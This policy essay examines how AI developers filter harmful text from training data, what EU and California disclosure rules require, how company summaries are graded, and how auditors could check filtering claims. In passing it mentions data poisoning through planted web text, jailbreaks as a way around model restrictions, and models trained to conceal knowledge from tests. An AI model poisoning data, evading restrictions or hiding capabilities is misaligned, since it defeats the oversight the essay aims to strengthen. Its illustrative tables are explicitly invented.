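| Definition | Posts that demean or threaten people because of race or ethnicity, unless the author quotes such language to report or oppose it |
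| Who set it | The developer's data team, advised by 40 people, half of them from groups that the forum attacked; no government asked for the removal |
| Tool | A named version of a language model, with the full prompt |
| Decision | Remove matching posts from the main model's training data, but keep them in a restricted set for training a detector |
| Amount removed | 620,000 posts (31%) |
| Errors | 93,000 harmless posts removed; 69,000 racist posts missed |
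| Harm expected from keeping the posts | The model may repeat the abuse |
| Harm expected from removing them | The model may miss coded insults and lose evidence of how the forum radicalised people |
| Dissent | Six advisers wanted to remove the whole archive; two historians wanted to keep all of it |
| Review | After 12 months, or earlier if the developer changes the prompt or the model that applies it |

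The two fields about expected harm follow Stranisci and colleagues, who asked annotators what harm could come from keeping a sentence and from removing it. They sorted the answers into seven kinds of harm for each. If developers used shared lists like these, readers could compare the developers' reasons even when their definitions of harm differed.

The filter looks respectable on the totals, which imply a precision of 85% and a recall of 88%, but it looks worse when the harmless posts are broken down.

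| Harmless posts | Number | Wrongly removed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting to racism | 40,000 | 14,000 | 35% |
| Others in African American English | 60,000 | 12,000 | 20% |
| All the rest | 1,304,000 | 67,000 | 5% |
| Total | 1,404,000 | 93,000 | 7% |

The filter wrongly removes 7% of harmless posts overall, but more than a third of the harmless posts in which somebody argues back. The developer would have to estimate these rates by having people check samples, with extra checking for small groups. If the 20% came from a sample of 200 posts, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 14% to 26%, and the developer should record that range.

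The record should also include the archive's effect on a model. The developer could train small models on the whole archive, on the filtered archive, and on the same amount of civil discussion from another forum. All the models would get the same post-training before testing. The 4chan study by Li and colleagues did not include a comparison with civil posts.

| Invented results | Racist posts recognised | Racist replies to test prompts |
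|---|---|---|
| Whole archive | 84% | 3% |
| Filtered archive | 81% | 2% |
| Civil posts instead | 80% | 2% |

These results wouldn't settle the matter. A developer with a separate detector might be more willing than one without to give up three points of recognition for slightly fewer racist replies. A one-point difference could also be due to chance unless the developer trained several models of each kind. But critics would be arguing about the same numbers and could say which trade-off they would have made.

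Nobody could write a record like this for every website in a crawl. ROOTS combined 498 datasets, but a web crawl covers millions of sites. A realistic rule might require one record for each filter and separate records only for large or disputed sources.

### Would disclosure change anything?

A company could publish all this without changing its practices. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways disclosure rules for AI data fail. Some rules require information that can't serve their purpose, some aren't enforced, and some produce accurate information that has no effect on what companies do or what the public understands.

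Decision records could fail in each of these ways. A developer could satisfy a vague rule by writing that it "filters harmful content", which wouldn't tell readers how often the filter deletes posts that object to racism. False reports would be hard to catch because outsiders can learn very little about a dataset by questioning the finished model. Shen and colleagues expect that complaints may have to come from insiders, such as data workers or vendors who know that a report is wrong. Even accurate records might go unread. Shen and colleagues also cite research on 18 transparency policies, which found that public disclosures are often ineffective or counterproductive.

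Someone must have the power to act on what developers disclose. An auditor with samples of both the kept and the deleted text could check the error rates. A regulator could require the developer to answer serious objections in writing and to fix large errors before its next training run, since retraining the current model would usually cost too much. Hausenloy and colleagues propose auditors, but they don't say what happens when an auditor disagrees with a developer's definition.

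Publication has some value even without such powers. An article in Lawfare argues that a few employees currently shape leading AI systems through opaque internal processes, and that published principles give other people something to contest. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's rules as a public reference point for criticising its approach. The benefit is modest because the company can still reject the criticism.

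### Capture and evasion

Open processes attract people who care a great deal about the outcome. If volunteers label the data, a political movement could sign up thousands of members to mark its opponents' writing as harmful, or its own as safe. Random selection largely prevents this, and Huang and colleagues used a survey company to recruit their sample. But a random sample includes few people from any small minority, so a developer might add a panel from the affected groups. Somebody has to choose that panel, and an advocacy organisation may not share the views of the people it represents.

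Developers can limit the damage by recording how they recruited people and reporting each panel's views separately. They should also weigh objections by the reasons given, not by the number of people who object. For example, one historian pointing out that the filter deletes court transcripts is a better reason to change it than 10,000 identical emails.

The organisers can also steer a process towards the results they want. In the consultations by Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies or their partners chose the examples, moderated the statements or decided which results to use. Much of this was unavoidable, since somebody has to remove duplicates and nonsense. Publishing the rejected statements would let outsiders check whether the organisers removed anything else.

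Another worry is that someone who wants to slip propaganda into training data could read a published filter's word list and avoid those words. This risk is real, because attackers can plant text on public websites that developers are likely to collect. It matters less for the forum archive, where people wrote their posts years before anyone thought of filtering them. For weapons-related biology, a malicious reader could use a published list of the most worrying technical terms to learn what to study.

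Developers could deal with this by publishing the definition, the error rates and some examples, and showing the exact terms and cut-offs only to an auditor. The more they hold back, the more the public has to trust the auditor. For racist text, full publication is probably worth the risk. BigScience published its filtering code and cut-offs for every language.

### Could censors use the same system?

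*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) points out that methods for making AI models safe work equally well for whoever controls them. It compares three places where a censor could intervene. Changing a deployed chatbot's hidden instructions is cheap and quick but superficial. Post-training has a deeper effect, though people can sometimes undo or bypass it. Filtering pretraining data takes the most money, expertise and access, and has the most fundamental effect, because a model can't repeat a fact it never encountered unless somebody supplies it later.

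Their main example is China. They cite *Financial Times* reporting that Chinese companies begin by removing "problematic" information from their training data and building a set of sensitive keywords. Chinese authorities have also blocked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, and the Communist Party's newspaper has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training. Studies they cite found that Western models also give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, apparently because the available text in that language reflects state censorship.

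Every filter suppresses something, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to distinguish misuse from ordinary safety work. They count a case as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it. The second test supports keeping public records, because users could then see the decision and, if they also had a right of reply, challenge it.

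Records would do little against a determined government, however. China already publishes its standard for training data, but people there can't safely campaign to change it, which is a bigger problem than a lack of openness. A field for dissent would therefore be useful only in places where people can safely disagree with the rules.

Mandatory reporting could make censorship easier. A government that held every large developer's dataset could search them all for a banned newspaper's articles and press the developers to delete them. Hausenloy and colleagues mention strict security against leaks, but not protection against the auditor's own government. An auditor independent of ministers would reduce this risk, and so would courts that can overturn orders to remove text. Records should also name any government that asked for a removal, as the invented record does.

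Some people think the danger is exaggerated. Ball and Hackemann consider the argument that governments have simpler tools, such as banning a model altogether, and that courts in democracies would block the worst abuses. They reply that this depends on a strong rule of law and on governments being able to enforce it, even against foreign companies. Others take the danger seriously enough that they would stop work on AI alignment. They see jailbreaks as a safeguard, because jailbreaks let people get around a model's restrictions much as VPNs let them get around a national firewall. Ball and Hackemann reject stopping alignment work because unaligned models can do serious harm. Jailbreaks also wouldn't help much against pretraining filters, since they can't recover a newspaper that the model never trained on.

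They recommend giving independent auditors access to training data and methods, and developing tests that detect suppressed information without the developer's help. Such tests would matter most where a government controls both the developer and the auditor. They also want several competing models to survive, so that users who find a gap in one can turn to another. A mandatory filter with a single set of official criteria would weaken that protection, because every large model that complied could have the same gap.

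## What do developers disclose today, and can outsiders check it?

No law requires developers to publish a record like the invented one for the forum archive. The EU and California require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but these mostly cover where the data came from, not what developers removed.

### The EU's public summary

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a summary of the content used to train it. Developers fill in the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty covers every stage of training, and free, open-source models are not exempt. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

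Harmful content comes up only near the end of the form, in a section called "Removal of illegal content", which has a single box for a general description of the measures the developer took. The Commission gives blacklists, keywords and classifiers as examples, and advises using such measures on data likely to contain child sexual abuse material, terrorist content or pirated works. Developers don't have to include details that would reveal trade secrets.

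The section covers only content that is illegal under EU law. A developer can therefore leave out how it handles legal but racist text, papers on virus transmission, or stories about malevolent machines.

The form also doesn't show how much data a developer removed. Developers report the size of their data after filtering, and only in broad ranges (the middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens). If a developer deleted 31% of a forum's posts, its summary would probably look the same as if it had deleted none. If it deleted all of them, it wouldn't have to include the forum in its list of crawled websites, because the list covers only sites whose content it used in training.

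The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, writes that the office can also demand documents, access a model, order changes and have a model taken off the market. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

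These powers go further than the checks the European Commission has planned for the summaries. According to the Commission, the office may verify that a company has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether the company trained on specific content. A company that falsely claimed to have removed terrorist content might therefore pass the check.

### Documents for regulators, and California's law

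The AI Act also requires developers to prepare technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must describe how the developer curated its data, including by cleaning and filtering, and how it detects unsuitable sources. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a form for this documentation.

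Another chapter of the Code, on safety and security, applies to the most advanced models, which may pose what the Act calls systemic risks, such as helping somebody make a weapon. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, lists filtering and cleaning training data among the Code's examples of safety measures. These are only examples, so a developer can rely on other safeguards instead. Developers who sign the Code must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before releasing the model. A developer that relied on removing virology papers would presumably describe the filter in that report, which the public might never see.

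California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data behind their generative AI systems, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and for what purpose. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring developers to tell the public why they removed data, but a developer can answer with a phrase such as "to improve quality and safety". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic were broad descriptions that closely followed the statute's wording.

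Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, a commentary on one of those disclosures, argues that the law demands precision about the wrong things. Developers must give the date they first used each dataset, but they don't have to say whether the data contained information about biological weapons or what steps they took to filter it. Some developers think the law already demands too much. xAI sued to block it in December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets and violate its right to free speech.

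A newer California law, SB 53, makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They could mention data filtering in those publications, but they don't have to.

| Document | Who can read it | What it covers about filtering |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Anyone | Measures against illegal content, in general terms |
| EU technical documentation | Regulators, on request | Methods of cleaning and filtering, and of detecting unsuitable sources |
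| Report under the EU's Code | The AI Office | Filtering, if the developer uses it against systemic risks |
| AB 2013 summary | Anyone | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and the purpose |

Neither of the public documents has to include the developer's definition of harm, the amount it removed or the filter's error rate.

### What companies write

In its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions filtering for safety in six places but never explains what counts as unsafe. It says that it screens its data for illegal content, but says only that the measures "may include" tools such as hash-matching. Read literally, this doesn't confirm that the company used any particular tool.

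Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) covers illegal content in one sentence that lists filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking. Scoring and blocking could describe almost any filter. The form also has an optional box for other information about data processing, where both companies could have described how they treat legal but harmful text, but both wrote that it was not applicable.

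Vague wording can also let one document cover several models. OpenAI states that its disclosures about data apply to GPT-6 Astra and all later releases in the model's lifecycle. The Commission allows developers to use one summary for several models only when the contents would be identical for each, which is easy to achieve if the summary is general enough. A developer could then change its cut-off for hate speech between two versions without having to update the summary.

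OpenAI and Anthropic are not unusual. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reviewed the summaries available when enforcement began. Its report, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), quotes similar "may use" language from Microsoft. It also found that xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, or any other relevant measure, in the section on illegal content. This doesn't prove that xAI removed nothing, but child sexual abuse material is the one kind of content that nearly everybody agrees developers must remove, and the form includes a direct question about it.

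Companies sometimes reveal a little more in documents that no law requires. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro names pornographic and violent content. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the American company Reflection published in November 2026 with its first open-weight model, has a paragraph naming categories such as sexual content and personal data. These categories are more informative than "safety", but a reader can't tell from their names whether the filter kept a page on contraception.

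The Beam report is much more precise about the finished model. According to its abstract, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Developers could likewise publish the share of harmful documents a filter removes and the share of harmless ones it keeps. They would need labelled documents to measure this, but anyone who trains a classifier needs those anyway.

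Fully open projects disclose far more. The team behind Apertus published its toxicity filter's rule, so outsiders can estimate how much harmless English text the filter removes, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for GPT-6 Astra. For Apertus 1.5, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) refers readers to the first version's technical report and states that it used the same code with slight changes.

### How well companies comply

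The lab has also graded the summaries, using 242 questions developed in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The questions include whether the developer gave its name and whether it gave its contact details. Each answer gets no marks, half marks or full marks, weighted by importance. The researchers combine the results into one grade for transparency (how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is) and another for usefulness (how easy it is to find and understand).

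In January 2026, a search found only four training-data summaries, plus a Microsoft document that looked like one. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by 7 August, five days after enforcement began. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80, of which the lab has graded 64. It also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary and don't have one. The threat of fines probably contributed to the increase in summaries, although developers also released many new models during those months.

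| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Only six of the 64 summaries got an A or A+ for transparency, and all six came from European developers. Some of these developers are small and have far less money for lawyers and paperwork than OpenAI or Google, so cost is unlikely to be the main reason for the big companies' poor grades.

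Blankvoort and colleagues counted the form's optional boxes as if they were mandatory, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law. A company can also get a high grade without revealing much. Bria, which makes image generators, got an A for usefulness in the first round, but it trains only on licensed data, and the form asks very little about such data.

The grades are an especially poor guide to filtering. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's summary 90% for transparency on data processing, the part that includes the single sentence about illegal content, and 36% for its description of public datasets. Data processing accounts for only 17 of the 242 questions and also covers copyright. The form requires only a general description, so a company can score well by providing one. The researchers worked from the published documents, so a perfect score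 for "correctness" doesn't mean they checked the filter.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers more than the EU form, including computing power and how people use the models. In its 2025 edition, companies scored about 40 out of 100 on average, down from 58 the year before, though changes to some of the questions may explain part of the fall. Training data was one of the subjects on which companies disclosed least. xAI and Midjourney scored 14, but IBM scored 95, which shows that a large company can disclose most of this information and stay in business.

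### A report card for datasets

Developers could add numbers to these descriptions with the Data Safety Report Card that Maini and colleagues proposed in 2025. The first of its two parts is a chart of safety scores. To make it, the developer scores a sample of its training data on the researchers' scale from 0 (safe) to 5 and publishes the share of documents with each score.

For the second part, Maini and colleagues wrote a list of harmful phrases for each of 14 categories, based mainly on the MLCommons list, and used a search tool to count how often the phrases appear per million tokens. The counts provide a rough check on the scores, because a working classifier should give higher scores to text that contains more of the phrases. The portions of their data with lower scores did contain fewer of them.

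The card would take little effort to produce, and it would let a developer compare two datasets before choosing one. It would also show how many occurrences a small rate represents. A phrase that appears once per million tokens would appear 10 million times in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

But the card would miss a lot. Phrase counts can't distinguish a pamphlet from a history book that quotes it, so a corpus with many histories of racism could look worse than one with a moderate amount of racist abuse. They also miss insults that use ordinary words. The safety scores are meant to account for context, but they depend on the rubric, and under the team's own rubric a corpus with a lot of political argument would seem less safe.

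A developer could also get an excellent card with a bad filter. If it deleted every page that contains any phrase on the list, it would report zero in all 14 categories. It might also have deleted thousands of court rulings and medical pages, but the card would not show this because it describes only the text that remains.

Developers could improve disclosure by publishing two cards, one for the data before filtering and one for the data after. Readers could then see how much text the filter removed at each score. If it removed 90% of the documents that scored 5 and 40% of those that scored 1, readers would have good reason to ask what was in the second group. Developers would still have to publish error rates for particular kinds of text, such as posts objecting to racism, because neither the scores nor the phrases identify such text.

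### Checking a report against the data

A developer could also publish false numbers. The most reliable check would be for an auditor to read random samples of the kept and deleted text. The reading required ranges from surprisingly little to an impossible amount, depending on the claim.

Suppose a developer claims that fewer than one in 1,000 of the documents it kept are harmful. If the true share is *p*, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains no harmful ones is:

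(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this is about 5%. So if an auditor reads 3,000 documents and finds nothing harmful, the claim is probably true. But if the developer claims that fewer than one in a million documents describe how to make a weapon, the auditor would have to read about 3 million. Having a classifier pick out suspicious documents first would be more practical, but the auditor would then miss whatever the classifier missed.

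Wrongly deleted text is easier to check because it is much more common. If an auditor reads 1,000 deleted documents and finds that 150 are harmless, the filter's precision is probably between 83% and 87%. An auditor could therefore find out in a few days whether a filter deletes a lot of harmless writing, provided the developer has kept the deleted text.

The auditor would have to choose the samples, since a developer could otherwise pick flattering ones. To stop a developer from swapping files before an inspection, a regulator could require it to record a digital fingerprint of every document, kept or deleted, before training starts. The auditor could then confirm that the files hadn't changed, though not that the developer had trained the model on them.

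Auditors would also have to judge each document by the developer's own definition of harmful content. If they used a different one, they would confuse whether the filter did what the developer intended with whether the developer intended the right thing. Both questions are worth asking, but only the first is about whether the developer's report is true.

### Checking without access to the data

When a developer releases its filter, anyone can run it on public text. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters this way, and Maini and colleagues have also released their safety classifier. Such a test shows what a filter would remove, but not whether the developer used it or what cut-off they chose.

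For this to work, outsiders also need to know which text the developer started with. Common Crawl regularly publishes new versions, and the AI Accountability Lab found that most developers name Common Crawl without saying which version they used. It also found that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks large companies for the top 10% by amount of text. Anthropic, for instance, says its sources include addresses ending in .com, .org and .net. A historian checking whether a filter had deleted an online archive could not tell from this whether Anthropic had ever downloaded the archive.

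Outsiders can also test the finished model, which can work for checking a strong claim about its knowledge. If a developer says it removed all weapons-related biology from an open-weight model's training data, but the model does well on a hard test of that subject without looking anything up, either the filter failed or the model learned the material some other way. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the developer may have trained the model to refuse or to conceal what it learned.

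Outsiders learn less about the data by testing a model's behaviour. A model that never insults anybody may have trained on little abuse, or on a lot of abuse followed by effective post-training. The canary strings that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed would help in some cases. A model that can complete one of these unique strings must have trained on a page containing it, but a failure to complete it proves little, since models don't memorise everything they train on.

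An auditor could test the filter a developer actually uses, rather than rely on the developer's description of it, by planting documents in a crawl. Suppose the auditor adds 500 racist posts and 500 posts objecting to racism without telling the developer which they are. If the filter removes 450 of the racist posts and 150 of the others, it has caught 90% of the racist posts and wrongly removed 30% of the posts objecting to racism. The planted posts would have to look like ordinary ones, or the developer could treat them differently.

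Employees can also report false statements. As Shen and colleagues pointed out, insiders may be the only people who know that a disclosure is wrong. Gao reports that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers, and another where anyone can complain about a suspected breach. The first is probably more useful for catching false disclosures, because members of the public rarely have evidence about what a filter deleted.

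### What has to stay secret

Companies most often cite trade secrets as their reason for not disclosing more, and the European Commission largely accepts this. It designed its disclosure form so that developers can keep the details of their data curation confidential. For licensed data, developers only have to state whether they have signed any agreements and whether these cover text, images or something else. Companies do have a reason to protect their filters, since a good one can make a model better as well as safer. But a competitor would learn very little from knowing that a developer removed 2% of its documents as pornography and that 10% of those removals were mistakes.

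Privacy is a better argument against publishing samples. OpenAI and Anthropic say they train on some user conversations, depending on each user's settings. People may have described an illness or an abusive relationship in those conversations, and a safety filter may be particularly likely to flag the ones where they did. Perhaps even an auditor should see these only after software has removed the names.

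Copyright also limits what developers can publish. Anthropic's data includes text from physical works it acquired, and it can't simply post that text online. It could still let people search the corpus without downloading it, as BigScience did with ROOTS. This would be enough for a historian looking for a particular archive, but probably not for a researcher measuring error rates.

Dangerous material is the hardest for outsiders to check. A sample of the biology papers that a filter removed could point someone to research useful for making a weapon, so only a few vetted people should see it. With child sexual abuse material, most auditors can't lawfully look at the deleted files. They could instead add the fingerprints of harmless images to the list of known illegal files and check whether the developer's software removes those images.

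None of these reasons applies to a definition, a count or an error rate, except perhaps where the definition lists dangerous techniques. Companies may leave this information out because it could be used against them. A developer that reports how many illegal files its filter caught also admits that it downloaded them, and one that publishes an error rate gives critics a number to quote. A vague sentence avoids both risks, and so far it has been enough to fill in that part of the disclosure form.

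The Commission could change that without a new law, because it has reserved the right to revise the form. It could ask for the definition the developer used, the share of documents removed in each category and the results of a check on a random sample. Blankvoort and colleagues also found that the form's open-ended questions produced answers that were hard to compare, and they want it to be more structured. For filtering, a few number-only fields would be a good start.
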